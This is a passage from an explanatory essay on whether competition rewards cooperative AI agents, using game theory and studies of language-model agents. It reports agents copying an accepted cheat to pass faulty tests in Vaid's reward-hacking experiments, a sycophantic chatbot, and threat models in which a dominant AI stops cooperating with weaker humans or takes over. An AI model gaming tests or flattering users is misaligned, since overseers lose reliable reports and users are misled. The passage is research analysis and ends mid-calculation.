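Here u is how much more useful Eastly is than Westly to the person making the wish, which is usually negative. The term d is the value villagers place on the harm Eastly prevents, and b is how much newcomers underrate Eastly. The term a is the part of Westly's exaggeration that word of mouth can correct, and s is the share of villagers the news has reached.

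With Lewis-Sandy's main settings (u = −0.1, d = 1, b = 0.3 and a = 0.8), the advantage is −0.4 + 1.1s, which becomes positive once the news has reached 36% of the village. If the news reaches as many villagers as already use Eastly, 36% is also the tipping point. Below it, villagers tend to drift back to Westly, and above it, Eastly very probably takes over. Selection favours Eastly overall only if the tipping point is under half.

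That condition is demanding. In this example, d must be above 0.85, so villagers have to value the harm prevented almost as highly as all of Westly's exaggeration. If they care nothing about harm to their neighbours (d = 0), Eastly looks worse by 0.3 even when everybody knows the truth about both genies. So even with accurate information, a market rewards a considerate agent only if customers care enough about the people it spares.

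The number of villagers also matters. Lewis-Sandy counts only those who form independent judgements, so a million people who repeat the same few reviews could count as a handful. In the example, eight independent villagers are enough for selection to favour Eastly. But in larger villages, a few early adopters are less likely to start a wider shift, and the expected wait for one grows exponentially with the number of villagers. If the randomness in villagers' choices is a tenth of Westly's exaggeration, each additional villager roughly doubles the wait. Eastly has to win before the shared resource runs out, and even a vast supply lasts long enough only if the number of independent villagers is modest.

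### Why winning the market may not prevent harm

Eastly minimises harm by its own measure. Suppose it counts only deceit, because villagers once said they valued honesty above everything, when in fact they object to greed just as much. It then grants a wish that reduces harm from deceit by 3 units and increases harm from greed by 5. Eastly counts this as a gain of 3 units, although the village is 2 units worse off by the villagers' own values.

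The outcome depends on how useful Eastly is to the person making the wish. If it is less useful than Westly, a bad enough mismatch makes villagers drop it and keep living with Westly's harms, which eventually become obvious. If it is much more useful, by around 0.8 units or more in Lewis-Sandy's calculations, it can take over the village while making everyone worse off, because each villager gets a good wish but also a small share of the damage from everyone else's.

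Villagers learned about Westly by comparing it with a rival, but once everybody uses Eastly, they have no rival to compare it with and can't discover their mistake. Nothing in the model can then reverse the outcome. The same applies to a perfectly calibrated Eastly if some of its harms surface only after it has won. Lewis-Sandy concludes that the conditions for preventing harm are strictly narrower than those for winning customers.

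The GPT-4o episode met the model's more optimistic assumptions, since users could recognise the flattery and talked about it in public. Many uses of AI don't meet those assumptions, because people usually consult chatbots alone, and people harmed by someone else's agent may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### When an automated check accepts a cheat

Much of the selection now happens without a customer or developer watching. Automated tests accept or reject an agent's work, and other agents build on what passes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this affects cheating.

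The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

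The 94% figure applies only to this model. In a later experiment, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% when the record contained no accepted cheat to 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It may not be reliable in every setting, though. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

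Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission to cheat. With no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. But the cheats also showed agents how to pass the tests, which may be why rejecting them helped only somewhat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. After warnings from honest teammates, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted.

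Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. Every task also contained a test that honest work couldn't pass, so ordinary work may offer less temptation to cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

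Vaid used released models and did no further training, so the models themselves had not changed. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen an agent that rarely cheats, while a customer who ran a team of them could have seen agents that nearly always cheat. Vaid recommends testing models in groups where they can see one another's graded work, and accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

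### How much of the design space do developers explore?

Developers today try out only a small part of the range of AI systems that could be built, whereas arguments about ruthless competition often involve a hypothetical contest across the whole range. A leading model costs so much to train that only a few companies can afford one, and new models inherit much from earlier ones. The first AI system with great power may therefore be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. If so, the choices that a few companies make now could matter more than which traits would win an open contest.

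This is a good reason to doubt that selfish systems must prevail, but it doesn't make today's models a safe starting point. If the leading models share a flaw, their successors may all inherit it. Behavior also varies widely within the small range that developers explore. Vaid's experiments included two models built by OpenAI, and a single accepted cheat in the record led 96% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna to cheat, compared with 58% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra.

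The argument could also stop applying if people release agents that earn their own money, keep learning and rewrite their instructions. Those agents could explore possible designs much faster than a few companies do. Written instructions are very easy to change, and in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, selection on instructions alone greatly changed the agents' accuracy in 25 rounds.

While companies remain in charge, their successors will inherit the traits that the companies could detect well enough to select for. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests revealed bad conduct. The company would have had no reason to hold back a model with the same faults that behaved well throughout those tests.

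## When does cooperation win among rivals of similar strength?

When two agents share a database for a single day, each does better by skipping its checks. If their firms share it indefinitely, an agent that skips its checks today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton showed that cooperation can be stable when the two sides are likely enough to interact again. Most arguments that competition rewards cooperation rest on this result, including Millidge's argument that rival AI systems might come to share something like human values.

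### Meeting the same rival again

Suppose the two agents are about equally strong, and each can see every evening whether the other did its checks. The daily payoffs are still 3 each if both check, 1 each if neither does, and 5 for an agent that skips alone while the other gets 0. Each agent's rule is to check its half until the other skips, and then never check again.

Whether a selfish agent should skip depends on its discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the next day counts relative to this one. The factor also covers the risk that the arrangement ends. If the owner has a 10% chance of retiring the agent each night, δ is at most 0.9. The two options are worth:

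- Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect today and face defection ever after: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth 4.3 and defection 5.4.

Both agents in this calculation can be entirely selfish, so it supports the claim that cooperative behaviour is advantageous but leaves open whether a cooperative disposition is. It also shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will start, because if both agents always skip their checks, neither gains by starting to check alone. And if both know which day is the last, they have no reason to cooperate on that day, so they have none on the day before, and so on back to the start.

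Axelrod and Hamilton studied a milder rule called tit for tat, which cooperates on the first day and then copies the other player's last move. Because it forgives, an exploiter can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and with these payoffs the exploiter gains nothing from this only if δ is at least 2/3. But tit for tat can spread even when it is rare. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a permanent defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. In a population of defectors, tit for tat therefore comes out ahead once about 5% of its dealings are with other tit-for-tat players, compared with the 33% that rare cooperators needed in the one-day game.

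Mistakes do more damage. If each of two agents defects by mistake on 10% of days, the first mistake comes after about five days on average, and permanent punishment then ends cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating for each other's mistakes and cooperate only about half the time. Players who overlook an occasional defection do better, but they are easier to exploit.

Concealment also weakens the result. If an agent notices a skipped check only with probability p, cooperation holds when p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, so more patient agents, who have a higher δ, can cooperate with poorer monitoring. At δ = 0.9 they need to catch only 11% of skipped checks, but at δ = 0.6 they need to catch 67%.

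Language models seem to play this kind of game well. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament against 240 established strategies, where they matched and sometimes beat the best-known ones. They also responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

### Dealing with strangers

The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak's 2006 survey of the evolution of cooperation lists five mechanisms that can support it: kin selection, group selection, repeated dealings between the same partners, reputation, and networks in which agents deal only with a few neighbours, so that cooperators can cluster together. Repeated dealings may not help in a large population, where an agent may never meet the same partner twice.

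Reputation favors cooperation when enough potential helpers know who the cheats are. Suppose a helper loses c and the recipient gains b, and everyone helps strangers unless they know the stranger to be a cheat. Let q be the chance that a potential helper knows. In each round of giving and receiving, a cooperator gains b − c, while a cheat gives nothing and gains (1 − q)b on average, because only those who don't know will help. Cooperators therefore do better than cheats if qb > c. If the recipient gains four times what the helper loses, more than a quarter of potential helpers need to know.

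*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a weakness in this kind of reputation. When there are no cheats around, agents who would help anyone do just as well as agents who would refuse to help a cheat. The indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common by chance, which gives cheats plenty of victims. Better norms take account of whom an agent refused to help, so that turning away a cheat doesn't harm the agent's own reputation. Theorists have identified eight norms of this type that can keep cooperation stable.

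Stable norms may still be hard to establish. In the simulations in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, almost all of the eight norms did badly once agents made errors. Under one norm, the population cycled from followers of the norm to indiscriminate helpers, then to defectors, then back to followers. When followers sometimes helped agents with a bad reputation, the share of the population following the norm rose from 24% to 27%, but unconditional defection was still the most likely outcome.

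For AI agents, someone also has to supply the information. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) examines public gossip as a way for self-interested language-model agents to supply it themselves, without a central record-keeper.

Partner choice, the freedom to leave a bad partner for a better one, can discourage cheating without any plan to punish. Suppose an agent leaves as soon as its partner skips a check, and an agent without a partner earns 1 a day. An honest agent earns 3 a day. A cheat earns 5, then 1 a day until it finds a new partner. If the search takes one day, the cheat averages 3 and gains nothing by cheating. If it takes two, the average drops to 2.3. If new victims are available immediately, the cheat earns 5 every day. Partner choice and reputation support each other, since a bad reputation makes the search longer. Neither helps a firm that has only one possible partner.

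### Did competition make people kind?

Millidge set out the optimistic case in a December 2025 talk. The writer Scott Alexander had popularized, under the name "Moloch", the fear that sufficiently fierce competition removes every value that doesn't help its holder win. Millidge replied that human values came out of this kind of competition.

No single species of plankton has taken over, even though plankton compete hard in a nearly uniform ocean. When a species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to weaker parties joining forces against whoever is about to take over.

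On this account, human emotions also support cooperation. Affection bonds animals that help each other when in trouble. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist differences in power large enough to let one individual ignore everyone else. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice. Millidge counts liberalism among these social inventions because it lets people with different beliefs work together. He credits it with helping liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

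The economist Robin Hanson argues, by contrast, that selection among early humans most strongly favoured people who appeared to follow their group's norms while secretly plotting with allies. Those norms told people to share, and not to threaten others or form factions. He thinks people became more intelligent largely by getting better at evading them in this way. He sees the same pattern later, when the strongest selection came from war among farmers and from capitalism in industrial societies, and again favoured behaviour that people's own norms condemned.

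One reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if such behaviour is adaptive. Frequency-dependent selection may explain this, since cheats do best when most people around them are honest. Hanson's schemers also cooperated with their allies, so the theory is compatible with a good deal of real loyalty inside small circles.

Millidge and Hanson disagree mainly about how often people got caught cheating, and neither provides measurements that could decide between their accounts. In the database game with δ = 0.9, a cheat should stop if the daily risk of discovery is 20% but carry on if it is 5%. Millidge describes a world closer to the 20% case, and Hanson one closer to the 5% case. If Hanson is right, competition rewarded looking cooperative much more than having a cooperative disposition.

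### Would AI systems meet Millidge's conditions?

Millidge names six conditions for competition to produce kindness, the first of which is roughly equal power. Several agents can restrain one that is stronger than each of them, but not one that is stronger than all of them combined. AI developers with similar models might meet this condition for a time, but their models may not stay similar.

For cooperation to win, agents also need to gain from dealing with one another. Humans want many different things at different times, so they can usually find something to trade. An AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have fewer opportunities to trade, but both would still lose by fighting, so they have some reason to cooperate.

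Memory and reputation may favour cooperation among AI systems less than they first appear to. An AI system could keep perfect records for decades, whereas people forget old offences, and a system that expects to run indefinitely has no last day on which to cheat. But an agent's record is worth little if the agent can start again under a new name. A record of the underlying model may not help much either, because behaviour also depends on instructions and circumstances. In Vaid's experiments, copies of a single model almost never cheated or nearly always did, depending on their teammates' record.

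AI systems may communicate far better than humans do through speech if they can pass their internal states directly to each other. Millidge expects this to make cooperation easier. It would also make it easier to exclude anyone who can't communicate this way, including people, unless they connect their brains to computers, as Millidge suggests they might.

Cooperation also depends on agents being able to keep cheating and deception in check. Many human values exist to prevent them, so those values are useful only where agents can cheat and others can resist. If AI systems could read each other's thoughts, deception might become almost impossible. They would then cooperate extensively but have less use for anything like honesty or loyalty. For now, AI systems' motives are too hard to inspect for this to work.

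The last condition is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. A system that could do this might cooperate for as long as it benefited from cooperating, without holding any values.

AI systems could also stop being rivals by merging. An emperor who sends out a general risks a rebellion, which has helped to limit the size of empires. An AI system could reduce that risk by sending a copy of itself and staying in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks many minds might merge in this way, as single cells once combined into animals, and could form one mind with no rivals left. If joining is voluntary, the merged mind has to offer values that its members can accept, so it is unlikely to care only about something like paperclips.

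Millidge advises making as many AI systems as possible well disposed towards humans, even if developers differ on the details. A well-disposed majority would have strong reasons to unite against the few exceptions.

### Races that agreements can stop, and rivals that refuse to agree

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two dangers that the "Moloch" story treats as one. The first is a race that leaves everyone worse off. For example, two countries might build up weapons because each fears the other, although both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Similarly, several civilisations might burn up much of what they find in space to claim it before the others do. Everyone in such a race would gain from a binding agreement to slow down. Such agreements are hard to enforce, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make commitments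 more credible.

The second danger is that good values may themselves be a handicap, even if all useful agreements succeed. The claim that they aren't is called the strategy-stealing assumption, which takes its name from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy any competitive strategy open to others. For example, an agent that wants to make people happy can gather resources in exactly the same way as one that wants to make paperclips, and the two differ only in what they do with the resources at the end.

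Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent that values only growth, which he calls a "locust". If burning an entire galaxy let an agent reach the next one 1% faster, the paperclip maker wouldn't do it, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The locust would, since it has no other use for the galaxy. The paperclip maker would also welcome an agreement to expand more slowly and avoid the waste, but no one can negotiate that with the locust, because faster growth is all it wants.

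One reply is that defence may be easier than attack. Space is vast and moving armies takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a region first might need few resources to hold it. A commenter on the talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. Others doubted that defence would be easier, because the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets and a small group might be able to trigger destruction on a cosmic scale.

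The reply also works better against distant rivals than against neighbours. If two civilisations expand towards each other from different stars and each keeps what it reaches first, a 1% speed advantage gives the faster one about 50.2% of the distance between them. If both start from Earth at the same time, the faster one reaches everything new first.

Other handicaps are closer to present-day concerns. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or exploit people. It may also spend resources on protecting humans, who are fragile, or stop to reflect while a less careful rival presses on. Carlsmith notes that people often cite the success of liberal societies as evidence that decent arrangements win, but considers a century or so of data too little to judge all the political systems that could exist. Millidge draws on much the same history but disagrees with Carlsmith about how much it proves.

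A refusal to cheat can also be an advantage if others can verify it. If two selfish database agents with δ = 0.9 catch only 5% of each other's cheating, less than the required 11%, cooperation breaks down and each earns 1 a day. Two agents that are known never to cheat each earn 3 a day, and would do so even in a one-day game. In such cases selection could favour the disposition itself. If nobody can verify it, honest agents gain no such trust and just forgo the profits from cheating.

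Carlsmith also concedes that the strategy-stealing assumption is too easy to defeat if critics can imagine any rival they like. Real competition may never produce a true locust, and many agents with bad values will have handicaps too. Agents also can't be put in a simple ranking of competitive strength, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But Carlsmith expects steady pressure toward locust-like values, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake will tend to grow faster.

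An audience member objected that market competition means competing to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. They reward good conduct as long as people who value it hold most of the wealth, but would serve AI systems just as efficiently if those systems held the wealth instead. Carlsmith therefore favours some limits on competition, but warns that a power strong enough to impose them could also be dangerous.

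### Generations of generous and selfish language models

Researchers have begun to test how selection affects cooperation among language models. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. But the donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and follow the chain back through up to three donors.

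After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, five times for each of three models from 2024:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of the five runs. In those three, average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54%. In the two failures they were 44% and 47%, which suggests that a group needs a certain amount of initial generosity.
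- Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in some runs before cooperation collapsed.
- GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five.

The gap between Claude and Gemini groups widened when agents could punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and their groups became richer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and made themselves much poorer.

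These results don't establish that selection caused the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity could have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled for this in their arithmetic market by removing agents at random, and average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but it is too large to ignore. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, but they did find that the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two for GPT-4o.

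Most later studies use a different design, introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Researchers instruct a model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. A program then plays the strategies against one another with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a population of 12, successful types replace unsuccessful ones until only one remains.

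*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) ran this test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three prompt styles each. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, across the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

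| Starting population | Errors | Aggressive outcomes | If selection had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each type | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of each type | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other type | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other type | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

The results roughly match what the theory predicts. In long matches without errors, selection worked against aggression in every combination, even when two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive. Errors removed much of cooperation's advantage. Most runs with both errors and an aggressive majority ended badly, so Millidge's advice about the mix of agents in the population matters most when agents often misread one another.

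Cooperative agents won more often than any other type in 10 of the 12 combinations with equal numbers and no errors, though in several of these neutral agents won nearly as often. These near-ties matter little, because neutral agents cooperated almost fully with everyone except aggressors.

The advantage also depended on how poor the aggressive strategies were. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 45% as much as its cooperative ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones went from earning 61% as much as the cooperative ones to 91%, and the share of runs they won rose from 2% to 23%. They won more often largely because they had become less aggressive. Against each other, the rewritten strategies earned 2.4 points a round, compared with 3 for full cooperation and 1 for constant defection.

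*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test on four Chinese models. This time a single outside model turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't be mistaken for differences in cooperativeness. With equal numbers, no errors and the plain prompt, aggressive agents won an average of 5% of runs, the same as for the Western models, with a range from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative agents came first in only 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 when a different model wrote the code.

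Competition between groups may also help cooperation, which would fit Millidge's argument. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), two of three small models needed both repeated play and rivalry with another group to keep cooperating. The third was generally more cooperative, possibly because it understood the game less well.

### Why larger groups do worse

Two players can retaliate against each other, but many AI assistants will share something with a crowd of strangers, such as an online service that slows down when too many of them use it heavily. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told their assistant to act either for the group or selfishly, and tended to copy the model and instruction of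 users who earned more. The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64. The first game doubled all contributions and divided them equally. The second benefited everyone if at least half contributed. In the third, the assistants harvested a shared resource that could run out.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
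|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared contributions | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is scored from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Selfish instructions took over in all three games when groups were large, and welfare collapsed.

The first game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss is therefore almost twice as large in the larger group. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones, so they couldn't punish a cheat without hurting everyone. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who do very well and attract imitators. If half the users are group-minded, this happens by chance in one in 16 groups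 of 4, but practically never in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues deliberately left out reputation, communication and partner choice, which can sustain cooperation among strangers. They conclude that large deployments of AI assistants will need mechanisms like these. Their simulation also omits brand loyalty and the effort of switching, either of which would slow the spread of selfish instructions.

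GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four Western models in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches. But in the large groups of Willis and colleagues, selfish assistants running on it made up 65% of the population in the shared-contributions game and 80% in the threshold game. The model didn't change during the simulation. Users saw whose assistants earned more and gave their own the same instruction.

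## When does cooperation stop paying for the strongest agent?

Rivals of similar strength cooperate partly because each can make the other regret cheating. In *Of Justice*, a chapter of a 1751 book on morals, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to ever make people feel their resentment. Hume thought people would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but justice would not limit how people treated them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only human compassion would protect them.

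Hume thought people adopt rules of justice because the rules are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything in abundance or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, and people would stop respecting it after a shipwreck. Great inequality also makes the rules useless to the stronger side, which can take what it likes without suffering for it.

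Hume thought animals are plainly in this position. European colonists imagined Native Americans were too, and abandoned justice and even humanity in treating them, so believing oneself superior may be enough to end restraint. Hume also noted that men in many nations denied women any property. He thought men together were strong enough to keep this up, but that women could commonly break the alliance through charm and persuasion, so a group's strength matters only while the group holds together.

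Hume didn't say how unequal the two sides have to be. Two short calculations give an idea.

### When the strong lose little from a breakdown

In the database game, each agent earns 3 a day if both cooperate. An agent earns 5 if only it skips checks, but once cooperation breaks down, each earns 1. A selfish agent therefore cooperates if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose one agent acquires its own copy of most of the data, so that a breakdown hurts it less. Let P be what it earns each day when both agents defect. The other agent still earns 1. For the stronger agent, the two options are worth:

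- Always cooperate: 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect today and face defection ever after: 5 + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if δ ≥ 2/(5 − P).

| Stronger agent's daily payoff after a breakdown (P) | Discount factor it needs in order to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

At P = 3 the formula gives 1, and δ is always below 1 if the future counts for less than the present, so the stronger agent stops cooperating by that point. An agent with δ = 0.9 stops earlier, once P passes about 2.78. The weaker agent would still much rather cooperate, but it can no longer threaten anything bad enough to keep its partner cooperating.

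The stronger agent can reach this point without attacking anyone, just by needing its partner less. Anything that replaces the weaker side's contribution raises P, so an AI system that learns to do its human partners' work moves down the table even if its aims stay the same. This quantifies Hendrycks's point that reciprocity protects humans only while they have something to offer.

### Cooperation on worse terms

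Cooperation can survive on unequal terms even when equal terms fail. Suppose P is 3.2, so the stronger agent prefers a breakdown to equal terms. The weaker agent could offer to check its half every day and let the stronger one skip every fourth day. The stronger agent would then average 3.5 a day and the weaker 2.25, which is more than the 3.2 and 1 they would get after a breakdown. At δ = 0.9, neither gains by breaking this deal on any day of the cycle.

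The weaker agent can keep making concessions as long as it earns more than 1 a day. If both sides are very patient, some deal remains possible until P reaches about 4.3. Beyond that, no concession that leaves the weaker agent with more than 1 a day is enough to keep the stronger one cooperating.

This resembles extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other side's best reply while keeping most of the gain. Researchers have tested it on volunteers in the laboratory. Unequal terms can arise even between players with identical abilities and payoffs. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated two such players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player had one probability of cooperating after the other cooperated and another after the other defected, and gradually adjusted both to earn more.

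Fujimoto and Kaneko started the players from 10,000 combinations of these probabilities. Some pairs ended in full cooperation and others in constant defection. In a third group, one player cooperated more than the other and earned less, yet couldn't earn more by adjusting further. Small differences at the start could determine which player was exploited. When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5, lasting exploitation disappeared.

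These players learned in small steps and treated the other's strategy as fixed, so a player that could plan ahead might avoid this outcome. Still, the result suggests that continued cooperation is not a reliable sign of fair treatment. Humans could keep trading with a much stronger AI system, and even prefer the trade to the alternative, while their share of the gains shrinks.

### How much can the weaker side keep?

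The database game leaves out force. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) analyses what happens when two sides can either share something or fight over it. Suppose two agents divide a prize worth 1 per round, such as the output of a data centre. The stronger one can start a single fight, which it wins with probability p. The winner takes the whole prize for good, and each side loses a one-off amount c from fighting.

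A share s in every round is worth s/(1 − δ) to the stronger agent, and a fight is worth p/(1 − δ) − c. Sharing is therefore at least as good as fighting if:

s ≥ p − (1 − δ)c

With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the last term is 0.2, so the stronger agent accepts any share of the prize that is at least p − 0.2, where p is its chance of winning. It accepts an equal split until p exceeds 0.7. At p = 0.9, it needs at least 0.7. Even if it is certain to win, it will settle for 0.8, because it would lose as much by fighting as it would gain from the remaining 0.2.

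The weaker side makes the same calculation, and at p = 0.9 it would accept even a tiny share. So there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon considers this the central puzzle about war, because rational opponents should reach a settlement that reflects their strength and avoids the losses from fighting. Superior strength explains why the weaker side gets poor terms, but it doesn't explain why the two sides fight.

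The 0.7 threshold means only that the stronger agent wouldn't fight to overturn an equal split. The weaker side may still receive less than half. In Fearon's model, one side makes demands and the other can only accept or go to war, so the first side demands as much as the other will accept. If the stronger agent makes the demands and p is 0.7, it can take 0.9 of the prize. Something else has to keep the split equal, such as a custom that both sides respect or a stronger agent that chooses to demand less than it could.

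Patience has the opposite effect here from the one it has in the database game. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the last term shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, and an equal split fails once p passes 0.52. A patient agent has more to gain from a fight because it suffers the losses once and enjoys the prize for much longer. AI systems that expect to run for centuries may therefore be excellent partners in repeated exchanges but dangerous when a single victory would be permanent.

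Lowering the cost of fighting has a similar effect. With δ back at 0.9 and a cost of 0.5, an equal split fails at p = 0.55. Weak agents are safest when attacking them would cause the attacker heavy losses, even if the attacker would certainly win. A conventional war ruins cities and takes years, but an AI system that could seize a rival's computers overnight, without damaging them, might lose very little.

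### Stronger than anybody, or stronger than everybody

Most agents have more than one rival. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge distinguished being "more powerful than anybody" from being "more powerful than everybody". Coalitions matter most when an agent is stronger than any single rival but not stronger than all of them combined.

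For example, suppose one agent has a strength of 40 and faces four rivals with a strength of 15 each. Each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength involved, and δ is 0.9 and c is 2, as before.

| Opponents | Strong agent's chance of winning | Smallest share it accepts without fighting |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 40/55, or 0.73 | 0.53 |
| All four together | 40/100, or 0.40 | 0.20 |

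The strong agent would rather fight a single rival than accept half the prize. Against all four rivals together, it accepts 0.2, exactly an equal share among the five agents, so a united group can barely hold it to that share. If it were slightly stronger, it would refuse an equal share, even though it would still be weaker than the other four combined.

An agent stronger than all the others combined has a better than even chance of beating them at once. In this model, the smallest share it accepts rises gradually through that point, from 0.29 when its chance of winning is 0.49 to 0.31 when its chance is 0.51. Cooperation on equal terms has already ended by then, and the others' terms keep getting worse as the agent grows stronger.

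The coalition also has to act in time. Suppose the strong agent attacks one rival while the other three stand aside, and the winner takes over the loser's strength. The strong agent has a 73% chance of winning. If it wins, it has 55 units of strength and the remaining three have 45 between them, so it is stronger than all of them combined. It can reach the same position without a fight by offering one rival enough to change sides.

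If the strongest agent went on to fight the other three in turn, its overall chance of beating everyone would still be only 40%, the same as if all four had united from the start, and it would take losses in up to four fights. But after one win it can stop and demand better terms from the rest. The three bystanders would have done well to help the first victim, though each had a reason to leave the fighting to the others.

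Real fights may favour the larger side more heavily. If chances depend on the square of each side's strength, the agent wins 88% of fights against a single rival but only 31% against all four, so unity among the rivals matters even more. Millidge also raises the possibility that power eventually collects in one agent whatever happens along the way, because once a single agent has all of it, nothing remains that could take it back. A coalition therefore has to stop its strongest rival every time, since a single failure may be permanent.

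### Promises that a rising power can't keep

Rivals that see an agent growing stronger have a reason to act before it finishes growing. They may do so even if they know exactly what it wants and would prefer a peaceful settlement. Fearon traces this to a commitment problem, where two sides can't reach a deal that would benefit both because one would later have a reason to break it.

Suppose a rising power would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.5 from the next round onwards. The prize is still worth 1 per round, δ is 0.9 and a war costs each side 2. The declining side compares two options:

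- If it attacks now, it wins with probability 0.7, which is worth 0.7/0.1 − 2 = 5.
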